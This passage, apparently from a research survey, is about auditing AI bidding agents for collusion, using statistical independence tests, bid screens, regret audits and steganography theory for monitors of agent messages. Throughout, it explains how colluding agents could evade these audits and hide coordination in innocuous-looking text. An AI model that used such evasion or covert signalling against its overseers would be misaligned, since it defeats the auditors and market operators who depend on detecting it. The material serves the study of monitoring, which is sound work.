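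Kim and colleagues later showed that if behaviour changes gradually with the context, the rate of false accusations exceeds its intended level by at most a constant times √n × L × h, where h is now the width of the widest bin. More data therefore makes the problem worse unless the bins narrow, because a longer record makes it easier to detect the slight dependence that binning creates. They also prove that if the bins narrow too slowly, the test can accuse some honest pairs whose behaviour changes gradually almost every time. One of their remedies is to use two sets of bins. The auditor shuffles bids within narrow bins, which protects honest agents, and measures dependence within wide bins, which preserves the test's power.

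In July 2026, Chen, Hore and Barber showed in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence: an adaptive binning perspective* that bins can be as small as two days. The auditor sorts the days by gas price and pairs neighbours, without looking at the bids. A pair scores +1 if both agents' bids change in the same direction between the two days, −1 if they change in opposite directions, and 0 otherwise. The auditor adds up the scores, then recalculates the total for every possible combination of swapping or not swapping A's two bids within each pair. The p-value is the share of these combinations whose total is at least as high as the real one.

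For honest agents, the excess in the rate of false accusations is at most

4 × Σ (d_A × d_B),

where the sum runs over the pairs, and d_A and d_B are the total variation distances between each agent's behaviour on the two days. Because the bound multiplies these distances, it is enough for one of the agents to behave smoothly. For larger bins, each term uses the largest distances within the bin and is multiplied by the number of days minus one.

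The improvement over the older bound is large. Suppose gas prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each agent's probability of bidding high can change by up to 0.5 when the price moves by a tenth of its range. With 10,000 days grouped into neighbouring pairs, the excess averages at most about one percentage point. With 40 equal bins (roughly n^(2/5)), the older bound exceeds 100 percent, so it guarantees nothing.

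Small bins also help the honest agents that share a threshold. At most one pair of neighbouring days straddles it, and that pair changes the total score by 1. If the agents toss fair coins elsewhere, chance alone typically shifts the total by about 35, so one pair makes little difference.

Pairing reduces the test's power, though less than one might expect. Chen and colleagues analyse a model in which a weak hidden signal adds to both agents' bids, as a shared secret might. In this model, a test using two-day bins needs about twice as much data as the best possible test, and one using ten-day bins needs about 11 percent more. In other models that satisfy their conditions, pairs retain at least about a quarter of the best test's signal strength if the auditor already knows the form of the dependence, so they may need up to 16 times as much data.

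The impossibility theorem still applies to this theory. Chen and colleagues prove that for any pair of agents, the average of d_A × d_B across neighbouring days falls to zero as the record grows, but that it can fall arbitrarily slowly. To guarantee the test's level, the average has to fall faster than 1/n, or faster than 1/√n for well-behaved statistics that add up scores across bins. The auditor therefore still has to assume that the agents are smooth enough for the average to fall this fast.

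Neighbouring days also need to be similar. That is easy when the context is one gas price. But if it consists of ten independent numbers, each spread evenly over its range, a typical day is more than a third of a number's full range away from its nearest neighbour, even with 10,000 days of data. An auditor could match on fewer numbers, but would then have to argue that the others do not affect both agents.

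Linked agents can defeat the pairs as easily as they defeat wide bins. If B reverses A's bid whenever the last digit of the gas price is odd, positive and negative scores are equally common and cancel. Good power is guaranteed only if the agents' joint behaviour changes smoothly, and these agents have chosen behaviour that does not.

The table compares the four approaches. Where it lists an assumption as partly checkable, the auditor can check how each agent behaves separately, but this does not show how the two behave together.

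| Assumption | What it buys | Can the auditor check it? | How linked agents could violate or evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, including joint behaviour, changes gradually with the context | Accusations and certificates without repeated contexts, if the context is one or two numbers | Partly, by measuring each agent's response to small changes | Switch between matching and opposite bids on the last digit of the gas price |
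| The auditor can predict each agent's average bid well | A nearly correct level in long records, and a limit on average covariance | Partly, because low accuracy may reflect either poor predictions or a random agent | Make positive and negative covariance cancel across contexts |
| The auditor knows A's distribution of bids in each context | An exact level for any number of days, whatever B does | Partly, if A behaves the same way when studied | Change A's behaviour during the study, or use a form of dependence that the statistic misses |
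| Within each bin, at least one agent behaves almost the same on every day | A nearly correct level without a prediction model | Partly, by comparing an agent's responses within a bin | Keep each agent's own habits constant and vary only how their bids are linked |

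## Price audits, bid screens and the dependence of honest agents

Economists predicted firms' bids and correlated the prediction errors long before anyone proposed doing this for AI agents. Their results suggest how well such tests work on real records, where the auditor never has the complete context.

### Testing pairs of firms

Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, studied seal coating contracts in Minnesota and the Dakotas from 1994 to 1998. Seal coating means spreading oil and crushed rock on a road to make it last longer. The industry had a history of bid rigging. In the mid-1980s the owner of its largest firm received a one-year prison sentence for it, and the owners of two other firms were fined.

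Bajari and Ye test two consequences of competition. One is conditional independence, which means that firms' bids are independent of each other after controlling for everything about costs that all the firms can observe. The other is exchangeability, which means that costs alone determine how firms bid. If two firms swapped locations and workloads, their bidding should swap too, and no firm should bid less aggressively against one rival than against another with the same costs.

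To test independence, they predicted each bid from such facts as the firm's distance from the site, its backlog and the distance of its nearest rival. They then calculated the correlation r between two firms' prediction errors over the n auctions that both had entered, and converted it to

z = √(n − 3) × ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)],

which approximately follows a standard normal distribution if the firms are independent. Firms 2 and 4 met in 67 auctions and had a correlation of −0.52, so z was −4.66. Chance alone would produce a value this extreme about three times in a million.

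Of the 23 pairs that met at least four times, four failed at the 5 percent level, compared with about one expected by chance. A fifth pair, firms 2 and 5, failed the exchangeability test. Bajari and Ye set aside three of the five because they rarely met, which left two suspect pairs. They then asked two owners of seal-coating firms, who had more than 50 years of experience between them, what profit margins were realistic. Collusion by either pair would have implied margins far above what the owners thought plausible, so Bajari and Ye put the probability of competition close to 1, though they did not regard this as proof.

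Many more pairs failed in an early version of the analysis. Bajari and Ye described the pattern to contractors, who immediately pointed out that a firm's bids depend on how well it knows a state's regulations. Most pairs passed after Bajari and Ye added a measure of this knowledge. The contractors could not suggest a missing input that would explain the two pairs that still failed.

Part of the correlation between firms 2 and 4 may come from the method. The prediction model includes a separate term for every project, and fitting these terms makes the errors in each auction add up to zero. With three honest bidders whose errors vary equally, this alone gives any two of them a correlation of −0.5, and the average auction had 3.3 bidders. The method probably doesn't explain all of the correlation, because two other pairs that met more than 60 times had correlations of only −0.15 and −0.19.

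The tests gave a more troubling result for California highway contracts. *Is Collusion-Proof Procurement Expensive?* (Aryal and Gabrielli, 2015) applied them to the 14 pairs of large firms that had bid against each other at least 15 times. Thirteen pairs failed the independence test, 12 failed the exchangeability test, and none passed both. Nobody knows whether any of these firms colluded. Nearly all frequent rivals in California may have, but it seems at least as likely that the tests flag many honest firms. *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* (2020) argues that tests of this kind generally produce too many false accusations because they assume that honest firms always choose the best bid.

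Colluding firms can also pass the tests for independence and exchangeability. Bajari and Ye give the example of a cartel of all the bidders in which each firm calculates its competitive bid and submits 1.1 times that amount. The bids remain independent and exchangeable, and the buyer pays 10 percent more than the competitive price. Bajari and Ye knew of no real cartel that had deliberately passed both tests, but human cartels may not have tried.

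### Bids that make no sense for a competitor

An auditor can avoid the problem of missing inputs by asking whether each firm's bids make sense for a firm that is trying to win. Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2021) built a test on this idea in *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*. They had noticed that in Japanese public works auctions, where the lowest bid wins, surprisingly few losing bids were just above the winning one.

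To see why this is suspicious, suppose a firm with cost c bids b and expects to win with probability D(b). If it is competing, no higher bid b' should give it a larger expected profit:

(b − c) × D(b) ≥ (b' − c) × D(b').

Rearranging gives

b × D(b) − b' × D(b') ≥ c × [D(b) − D(b')].

The right side cannot be negative, because costs are not negative and a higher bid cannot win more often. So b' × D(b') is at most b × D(b), which means that raising a bid by 1 percent must reduce the chance of winning by at least about 1 percent. If the next-lowest bid is usually far above the winning bid, a small increase would barely reduce the winner's chance of winning, and a firm that was competing would have made it.

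This reasoning holds even if firms share any amount of information that the auditor never sees and their costs are correlated in any way. But it assumes that the firms' expectations are right on average and that winning today does not change a firm's future costs.

In the city of Tsuchiura, where there was separate evidence of collusion before October 2009, bidders could have raised their bids by 0.08 percent with almost no effect on their chances of winning. Chassang and colleagues conclude from this alone, with 95 percent confidence, that at most 87 percent of bids were competitive. The same firms could also have cut their bids by 2 percent and won 66 percent of the time instead of 23 percent. On average, that cut would have been profitable unless costs were above about 97 percent of the bid. A firm with costs that high gains little from winning at its current bid, so it has even more reason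 to raise it. Chassang and colleagues lower the limit to 40 percent by using both changes and assuming that firms mark up their costs by at least 2.5 percent.

The test also agrees with other evidence. After the Japanese competition authority investigated four groups of firms in the national data, the gap above the winning bid disappeared in three of the groups. The firms in the fourth group at first denied the charges and seem to have continued colluding for some time.

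Chassang and colleagues note that firms can fail the test without colluding, for example because they misjudge their rivals, and that a failure does not distinguish an explicit agreement from a tacit one. A pass is even less informative, because any firm passes if its bids would be competitive under some set of beliefs and costs. The test can therefore support accusations that are hard to explain away, but passing it is a poor basis for certifying that a firm is not colluding.

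### Auditing one agent at a time

If the grid operator's auditor has access to only one firm's agent, the simplest audit is to compare that agent's prices with a competitive benchmark. Much of the research on algorithmic collusion uses this comparison, including the earlier experiment with patient pricing agents.

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a more demanding audit based on calibrated regret. The auditor takes each price the seller charged and asks how much more the seller would have earned by always replacing that price with a different one, given what its rivals did. If σ is a rule for replacing prices, c is the seller's cost and x_t(p) is the quantity it would have sold at price p in round t, the calibrated regret over T rounds is

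max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [(σ(p_t) − c) × x_t(σ(p_t)) − (p_t − c) × x_t(p_t)].

A seller with low regret responded to the market about as well as it could, and Hartline and colleagues count such a seller as not colluding.

The replacement rule can treat each price separately, which matters when a seller has private information. In one of the paper's examples, both sellers charge most buyers a collusive price of 0.66, but Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and charges them 0.30. No single price for everyone would have earned Seller 1 more, so a simpler measure of regret does not detect a problem. Calibrated regret does, because it includes the gain Seller 1 missed by not replacing 0.66 with 0.60 while keeping its low price, which would have earned it about 8 percent more from the other buyers.

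Sellers can pass this audit even if their prices are strongly correlated. Hartline and colleagues allow this deliberately because, for example, hotels in a business district all face higher demand during the week and should all respond to it. If every seller passes, their joint behaviour approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller can gain by departing from the price suggested to it, even if the suggestions come from a shared random source. A pass is therefore evidence that a seller is pursuing its own interest, but it doesn't show whether the sellers are independent.

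Nevertheless, the audit is more like a certificate than most tests are. With enough data, a seller whose regret is below a chosen limit will probably pass, and one whose regret appears to be at least twice the limit will probably fail. The original version required the seller to try every possible price occasionally, so that the auditor could estimate what would have happened at other prices. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement and assumes the worst about prices the seller never tried, so missing data counts against the seller, which is appropriate when the seller is asking for a certificate.

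A seller can still pass the audit by acting as if its costs were higher than they are. The auditor usually doesn't know the true cost, so it uses whichever cost within a plausible range gives the lowest regret. Suppose that, given its rivals' prices, a seller charging p sells 100 − p units. Its best price is 55 if each unit costs 10, and 60 if each unit costs 20. If the auditor accepts costs up to 20, a seller whose true cost is 10 can charge 60 and show no regret. Hartline, Wang and Zhang found the same problem in simulations with learning algorithms that had settled on prices above the competitive level. The audit showed high regret when the auditor knew the cost fairly precisely and low regret when the range was much too wide. They conclude that a regulator may have to investigate what costs are reasonable.

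### Competitive bids, collusive combinations

Neither kind of audit examines how two agents' bids vary together. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes conduct that such audits can therefore miss. The paper divides each bid into a part that public information explains and an unexplained part. Under this conduct, each agent's unexplained part has exactly the distribution it would have under competition and is independent across rounds. Only the joint distribution differs, because the agents' unexplained parts tend to be high or low together.

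The complete history of any one agent then has the same distribution whether or not it is colluding. Any rule that uses only that history must therefore reach each decision with the same probability in both cases, so

power of the test = level of the test.

If a test of one agent flags honest agents 5 percent of the time, it also flags these colluding agents 5 percent of the time. The formula resembles Shah and Peters's theorem, but the cause is different. Here, contexts can repeat any number of times, and the auditor has not examined the second agent. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, a test that examined pairs of agents detected the collusion essentially every time.

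The conduct is profitable because the price depends on the combination of bids. Suppose two bidders compete to buy an item, the highest bid wins, and each bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. There are three simple ways in which the bids could combine:

| How the bids combine | Average of each bidder's bids | Average highest bid |
|---|---|---|
| Always equal | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Independent | 1/2 | 2/3 |
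| Opposed, so that they add up to 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

When the bids are always equal, the highest bid is the same as either bidder's bid and averages 1/2. When they are independent, the highest bid is below m only if both bids are, which happens with probability m², so it averages 2/3. When they are opposed, the highest bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 1/2 and 1, so it averages 3/4. The seller therefore loses a quarter of its expected revenue when independent bidders start to bid identically, although neither bidder's own record changes. The grid operator has the same problem as a buyer, since agents that share a list of coin flips make it pay the high price more often.

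Collusion that lowers the seller's revenue can also lower the colluding bidders' profit. If the two bidders each value the item at 1 and a third bidder always offers 0.9, they win less often when their bids move together, and their expected profit falls from 0.0093 to 0.0050. The colluding group did gain in the simulations where every bidder's behaviour had an unexplained part.

Xu and colleagues argue that the regret audit would also miss this conduct, though for a less clear-cut reason. The colluding agents have regret, because each could earn more by responding better to the other. But honest agents whose bids contain random noise also have regret, and in the simulations the colluding agents never had more. A limit high enough to pass noisy honest agents would also pass the colluding ones, and a stricter limit would fail both. They did not prove this in general, and the argument assumes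 that the unexplained part of honest bids is noise rather than a sensible response to something the auditor can't see.

### How alike are language models?

An auditor can catch secret coordination by checking whether two agents' prediction errors are correlated, as Bajari and Ye did. This only works if honest agents' errors are uncorrelated. Copies of one model may not meet this condition, because two copies that follow the same rule can produce the same record as two agents that agreed to follow it.

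Xu and colleagues measured this with 20 language models from 19 developers. They combined each model with three prompts to make 60 agents, and had every agent bid on the same 200 invented orders at each of five temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its output). They then predicted the bids from each order's features and correlated the prediction errors between agents, for the 60 pairs that shared a model and the 1,710 pairs that did not.

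At a temperature of 0.3, an auditor who used only two of the six features found an average correlation of +0.110 between agents with the same model and +0.023 between agents with different models. The strictest auditor used all six features, their squares and their combinations, and predicted each bid from a model fitted to other bids. This reduced the correlations to +0.053 for agents with the same model and +0.0001 for agents with different models. The table gives the strictest auditor's results at each temperature.

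| Temperature | Same model | 95 percent interval | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.070 | −0.025 to +0.154 | +0.006 |
| 0.3 | +0.053 | +0.030 to +0.078 | +0.0001 |
| 0.6 | +0.009 | −0.025 to +0.031 | +0.002 |
| 1.0 | −0.008 | −0.032 to +0.014 | +0.001 |
| 1.4 | −0.004 | −0.024 to +0.015 | −0.001 |

Only one of the five intervals for agents with the same model excludes zero, so the evidence for dependence under the strictest auditor is fairly weak. The evidence for the decline with temperature is stronger (p = 0.002). The averages also combine results that vary widely between developers, from −0.05 to +0.17 at a temperature of 0.3. Many of the models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were small or old, and newer models may behave differently.

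For two agents that each bid high half the time, a correlation of 0.053 corresponds to a distance from independence of about 0.03, well below the epsilon of 0.2 used earlier. An auditor would need about 2,800 rounds to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it in a single pair.

The dependence between copies may not be true conditional dependence, since copies that randomise separately are independent given everything they have read. Even the strictest auditor's formula may have missed part of how a model responds to the orders, and two copies would then depart from the formula in the same places. This would also explain the effect of temperature, which adds random noise to each agent's bids and so dilutes the shared pattern. Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators might require a higher temperature, but that would make the agents' bids more erratic. In the experiment, the spread of bids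 rose from 10.1 at the lowest temperature to 18.1 at the highest.

Models behave much more alike in forecasting than in bidding. According to Xu and colleagues, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that the forecasting errors of three independently developed models had correlations of 0.77 to 0.78. Xu and colleagues argue that this is because forecasts have a right answer, which all competent models approach, while bidding has none and leaves more room for each model's own strategy.

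Forecasting errors should also correlate for a statistical reason. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.5, and two unconnected forecasters each miss that figure by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the error is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast, both errors include the outcome's deviation from 0.5, which has a variance of 0.25. Each forecaster's own mistake has a variance of 0.0625, so the correlation is 0.25/0.3125 = 0.8. An auditor of bids would face the same difficulty if the agents were estimating something the auditor hadn't recorded, such as tomorrow's demand for electricity.

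Agents can also give the same answer when no answer is correct. In Anthropic's experiment, most of the agents chose the same name for a branch of code, even though there was no correct name. An auditor therefore can't assume that a correlation measured on one task holds for another.

### Dependence that more data does not remove

Xu and colleagues studied how dependent bidders are in a real market on Ethereum, a blockchain where firms called builders bid to have their block of transactions added next. They analysed 77,684 bids by 39 builders over 24 days. This market is useful because the bids are public and each bidder keeps a lasting identity.

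An auditor who wants to accuse at most 5 percent of honest pairs must set the correlation threshold high enough that 95 percent of them fall below it. If the bidders in each honest pair were independent, a longer record would let the auditor lower that threshold towards zero. To check this, Xu and colleagues calculated the threshold from samples of different sizes, using the 55 pairs that had bid together in at least 3,000 rounds. As a benchmark, they also shuffled the data to break any link between bidders.

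| Rounds used | Threshold from real pairs | Threshold after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.910 | 0.153 |
| 300 | 0.902 | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 0.898 | 0.050 |
| 3,000 | 0.893 | 0.028 |

The extra data removed most of the sampling error but almost none of the dependence. Some of that dependence came from operators that lawfully run several bidding identities. Excluding pairs known to share an operator lowered the threshold in the full data to +0.81, and also excluding pairs that bid at the same moments lowered it to +0.50. Even +0.50 is about 20 times the threshold that sampling error alone would require in a record of 20,000 rounds.

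Colluding bidders could avoid detection by staying below such a threshold. Xu and colleagues estimate that a group of five whose correlation stayed at +0.50 could take 4.6 percent of the sellers' revenue, and a pair about 0.5 percent.

In a market like this, the auditor could still certify some pairs but would have to refuse others, however long the record became. For yes/no bids that are high half the time, a correlation of 0.50 corresponds to a distance of 0.25. If bidders were as dependent as in the Ethereum data, at least one apparently honest pair in twenty would be too dependent to certify at an epsilon of 0.2.

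These pairs are only "apparently honest" because Xu and colleagues describe them as lawful or unattributed, and nobody has established that none of them colluded. If some did, the true threshold for honest pairs is lower than the estimate. The estimate may instead be too low, since the filter for simultaneous bids rests on the assumption that such bids come from shared infrastructure, and some may come from genuine competitors.

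The threshold also depends on what the auditor knows. Public information left about 45 percent of the variation between bidders unexplained, and builders may well respond to the same factors, which the auditor can't see. In the laboratory, giving the auditor all the features of an order removed the correlation between different models. So the Ethereum result shows that more days of the same data do not help, but a fuller record of the context still might.

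Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they connect the two halves of their study by argument alone, since the builders do not run language models and the language models were not bidding in a real market. Ambient dependence among AI agents in a real auction could be much lower than among builders, or higher if many firms buy the same model and data.

### Counting decision-makers

Five pairs of identities in the Ethereum data had correlations of up to 0.992 and almost never outbid each other. A collusion screen would have flagged them first, but a single operator controlled both identities in each pair, which is lawful. Xu and colleagues know of no bidding statistic that distinguishes this arrangement from a conspiracy, so they propose that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market.

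They illustrate the idea with the Herfindahl index, the sum of squared market shares. One divided by the index gives the number of equal-sized competitors that would produce the same concentration. The table below shows their results for one day of Ethereum data, with each bidder's share measured by how often it held the leading bid. The last column is calculated directly from the index.

| Way of counting | Bidders | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal competitors |
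|---|---|---|---|
| Every identity separately | 40 | 0.0655 | 15.3 |
| Identities grouped by known operator | 23 | 0.2277 | 4.4 |
| Also grouped by similar bidding | 20 | 0.2782 | 3.6 |

A market that seemed to have the equivalent of 15 competitors thus had about four. Most of the change came from ownership records. Grouping bidders only by how similarly they bid gave unstable results, and at one setting it merged two separately labelled operators and split the identities of a third. The ownership records were also incomplete. One of the two sources covered only builders that had won at least one block, and the two sources together identified 24 of the 48 builders active that day.

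Such a count would show the grid operator whether one company was secretly running both agents, but not whether two separately owned agents had an agreement. It also leaves open how to count two firms that rent the same model, since they have different owners but may leave the same decision to the same system.

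## What a monitor can learn from messages alone

Suppose the grid operator gives its auditor every message that agents A and B have exchanged, as well as their bids. The firms may have good reasons to let their agents talk, such as arranging repairs to a shared power line. The auditor could easily find an agreement in plain words, but would find it much harder to catch a message about repairs that also tells B, and nobody else, how A will bid.

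### The prisoners and the warden

Steganography hides the existence of a secret message, while encryption hides only its content. Gustavus Simmons introduced the standard illustration in 1983. Alice and Bob are in prison and want to plan an escape, but a warden reads everything they send each other. The warden allows ordinary letters but will separate the prisoners at the first sign of a code.

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a hypothesis test. Let P be the probability distribution of ordinary messages and Q the distribution of messages with hidden content. Cachin measures the security of a hiding method by the relative entropy between the two:

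D(P‖Q) = Σ P(m) × ln[P(m) / Q(m)],

where the sum runs over all possible messages m. It is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

This number limits every possible monitor. Whatever rule the monitor uses, it sorts messages into those that lead to an accusation and those that do not. Let alpha be the rate at which it accuses agents that send ordinary messages, and beta the rate at which it clears agents that send hidden ones. Ordinary messages then fall into the two groups with probabilities α and 1 − α, and the others with probabilities 1 − β and β. Sorting messages into groups discards information, so it cannot increase the relative entropy. Therefore

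α × ln[α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) × ln[(1 − α) / β] ≤ D(P‖Q).

If D(P‖Q) is zero, the left side must be zero too, which happens only when α = 1 − β. The monitor then accuses both kinds of agents equally often, and could do as well by guessing without reading the messages. Cachin calls such a hiding method perfectly secure.

### How quickly the evidence adds up

Usually the two distributions differ a little, and the monitor can read many messages. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, use three standard facts to work out what this buys. The best monitor's advantage, meaning its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate, equals the total variation distance between the two distributions. Pinsker's inequality says that this distance is at most the square root of half the relative entropy. And relative entropy adds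 up over independent messages, so after n of them

advantage ≤ √(n × D(P‖Q) / 2).

A relative entropy of 0.0001 per message is very small. An agent that began 5.3 percent of its messages with "Certainly" instead of 5 percent would produce slightly less. Over 1,000 independent messages the total is 0.1, so the monitor's advantage is at most √0.05, or about 22 percentage points. Over 10,000 messages it is at most √0.5, or about 71 points.

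The last two columns of the table come from Cachin's inequality, which gives a tighter limit than Pinsker's when false alarms are rare.

| Messages | Largest possible advantage | Highest detection rate with 5 percent false alarms | Lowest miss rate with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 points | 9 percent | 99 percent |
| 1,000 | 22 points | 21 percent | 90 percent |
| 10,000 | 71 points | 71 percent | 37 percent |
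| 100,000 | no limit | almost 100 percent | 0.005 percent |

In the "Certainly" example, the best possible monitor's advantage is about 17 points after 1,000 messages and 50 after 10,000. These are upper limits, so a real monitor may do worse.

The calculation assumes independent messages, which agents in a conversation rarely produce. Without independence, the monitor has to compare whole transcripts. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two coin flips. Suppose an honest agent flips a coin to choose yes or no in each of two messages, while another agent flips once and repeats the choice in the second message. Each message on its own has exactly the right distribution. But the two choices match half the time for the honest agent and every time for the other, and a monitor can detect this difference only by looking at both messages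 together.

Pandey and colleagues also measured how much it helps a monitor to see more messages. They had a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, route incident reports while leaking one private bit in each message. A receiver recovered the bit in all 8,192 test rounds, and the model still chose the right route 98.6 percent of the time, compared with 98.9 percent for the honest version. Monitors that looked for generally odd text did no better than chance. A monitor that knew how the leak worked ranked a leaking message as more suspicious than an honest one 64.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When it judged 16 messages at a time, this rose to 97.2 percent.

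That monitor knew what to look for, and the leak changed the distribution of messages. An auditor may not have these advantages. When Pandey and colleagues used a leak designed to leave the distribution unchanged, the receiver still recovered the bit in 97.7 percent of rounds, but the monitor's score fell to 54 percent.

### The square-root law

If hidden content leaves a trace in the text, the amount that agents can hide securely grows only with the square root of the amount of text they write, so agents that write more must hide proportionally less to avoid detection. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) describes this square-root law.

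To see why, treat the text as n yes/no symbols that are normally "yes" half the time, and suppose that the m symbols used for hidden content are "yes" 60 percent of the time. The overall share of "yes" then rises by 0.1 × m/n. For small changes, relative entropy grows with the square of the change, so here it is about 0.02 × (m/n)² per symbol, and over the whole text

n × 0.02 × (m/n)² = 0.02 × m²/n.

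The total stays constant if m grows in proportion to √n. If the agents use 100 symbols out of 10,000, the best monitor has an advantage of about 8 points, the same as if they use 1,000 out of a million. If they instead kept using 1 percent of the symbols, the advantage would rise to 68 points at a million symbols and to nearly 100 points at 100 million.

Ker's simplest version of the theorem assumes that the symbols are independent and that hidden content affects each one separately. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) extends it to text in which each symbol depends on the one before. The agents also need a shared secret key whose length grows at least in proportion to the hidden message. *The square root law of steganography* (Ker, 2017) distinguishes these theorems from the law as a rule of thumb, which has been a robust guide in practice.

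The square-root law does not hold if the agents can match the distribution of ordinary text exactly. No trace then accumulates, and the hidden payload can grow in proportion to the length of the text. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) gives the exact condition for a simple radio channel. The payload can grow linearly if some mixture of the signals the eavesdropper receives when the transmitter is on looks exactly like the signal it receives when the transmitter is off. Otherwise, the payload grows with the square root of the transmission's length.

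The 2009 paper on Markov covers argues that nobody is likely to match complex material such as digital photographs exactly, because nobody knows its distribution. This argument is weaker for text that an AI agent writes itself. A language model computes a probability for every word it might write next, so it has much better access to the distribution of its own text than a photographer has to that of photographs. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) notes that a sender who can write the innocent-looking material, instead of only altering it, can avoid the limit set by the square-root law. An auditor should therefore not rely on that law to keep the hidden payload small.

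Even where the law holds, it may not help the grid operator much. Bash and colleagues point out that a hidden channel can carry a significant amount of information even though its rate per symbol falls to zero. The agents in the auction need only one bit a day, for "high" or "low". If each of the 1,000 symbols in the example carries about one bit, a million symbols would be enough for more than two and a half years of auctions. A limit on a channel's capacity would have to be very tight to prevent such coordination.

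### Monitors with limited computing power

The limits described so far apply even to monitors with unlimited computing power. Because real monitors have less, agents can escape detection without exactly matching the distribution of ordinary text.

*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) defines secrecy against such monitors with a game. The monitor, called the warden, first collects as many samples of ordinary messages as it has time for. It then receives messages that are either ordinary or contain hidden text that the warden chose, and guesses which kind it received. Its advantage is the difference between how often it guesses "hidden" in the two cases. A method of hiding text is secret if this advantage is negligible for every warden with a feasible amount of time and data. "Negligible" means that as the secret key gets longer, the advantage eventually falls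 below one over any fixed power of the key's length.

Hopper and colleagues proved that such methods exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. An auditor who trusts encryption to protect the operator's data should therefore expect undetectable messages to be possible.

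Under this definition, the relative entropy between ordinary and message-carrying text can be large. A monitor with unlimited time could try every key and see whether one reveals a meaningful message. But a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying a trillion per second would take about 10¹⁹ years. Waiting for the 100,000 messages that the earlier table suggests are enough does not help against this kind of secrecy, because the record contains the evidence but no feasible calculation can extract it.

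*Undetectable Conversations Between AI Agents via Pseudorandom Noise-Resilient Key Exchange* (Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2026) shows that reading transcripts alone cannot rule out covert coordination between AI agents.

Results of this kind hold only if ordinary messages contain enough randomness. Hopper and colleagues require every possible next block of text to have a probability below one half, whatever came before it. An agent that can only reply "received" cannot hide anything in the text of its replies, while one that writes free-form emails easily meets the condition over a few sentences. The proofs also assume that the sender can draw repeated, independent samples of what it would ordinarily write. A language model can do this routinely, but Hopper and colleagues call the assumption the weakest point of their methods because a person cannot write the same email afresh many times.

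### Not knowing what honest text looks like

The theorems usually favor the monitor by assuming it knows the distribution of ordinary messages. Cachin warns that the value of any such analysis depends on how accurately it models real messages. For example, scrambled bits are perfectly secure if ordinary messages are also random bits, but no warden would let prisoners exchange pages of random bits.

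A monitor of AI agents may have no trustworthy model of normal messages. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue that building such a model for a language model's written reasoning is circular, because collecting examples of honest text requires already knowing which texts contain hidden content. Examples from another language model do not solve this, because normal text varies a lot between models and training methods. The same problem arises with messages between agents. If agent A has been hiding content from the start, a monitor trained on A's past messages will learn to treat that content as normal.

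As with the estimate of A's bidding habits, a slightly wrong reference leads to false accusations in long records. Suppose an update to an honest agent's model raises the share of messages that begin with "Certainly" from 5 to 5.3 percent. A monitor that tests this share against the old figure at the 5 percent significance level then has a 99 percent chance of falsely accusing the agent after 100,000 messages. The hidden content in the earlier example could cause a change this large, so a monitor that ignored changes of this size would also miss hidden messages.

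Many researchers avoid needing a reference by asking another language model whether a text looks suspicious or illegible. Anwar and colleagues object that this method can miss hidden content that looks entirely normal and flag strange text that is a harmless product of training. They quote an oddly worded passage from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and say it is unclear whether the wording hides something or is harmless.

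### When the messages match exactly

Suppose the monitor overcomes these obstacles: it knows exactly how honest messages are distributed, has unlimited data and computing power, and finds that the sender's messages match that distribution perfectly. Pandey and colleagues ask what it could then certify about the sender's private information. Their monitor knows how often each private record occurs, but not which record goes with which message.

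A monitor that sees only the messages can determine only a range for how much private information they reveal. Suppose the private information is one fair coin flip, and the sender chooses between two messages, which appear two-thirds and one-third of the time. If the choice of message is unrelated to the coin, the message reveals nothing. If the sender uses the rarer message only after heads, the message reveals 0.459 bits on average, which is the most any sender with these message frequencies can reveal. Every amount in between is also possible, and the monitor's data cannot narrow the range.

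The upper end is a genuine but weak certificate, and it does not simply add up over time. For two independent rounds, a sender who does not know the future can reveal at most 1.099 bits, which is more than twice the one-round limit.

More detailed monitoring does not necessarily help. Pandey and colleagues construct two senders for the routing task that always choose the correct route and produce the same joint distribution of true routes, messages and receiver actions, but one reveals nothing about a private bit and the other reveals it completely. They prove that the joint distribution of these three variables determines the total leak only if, for every version of the task, the task either fixes the rest of the private information or leaves the honest sender no choice of message.

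In the auction, a perfect match would show that agent A writes like an honest agent, but not that its messages are unrelated to its private costs. The auditor would need a trusted record of A's costs alongside each message to show that they are unrelated.

### Altering messages and looking elsewhere

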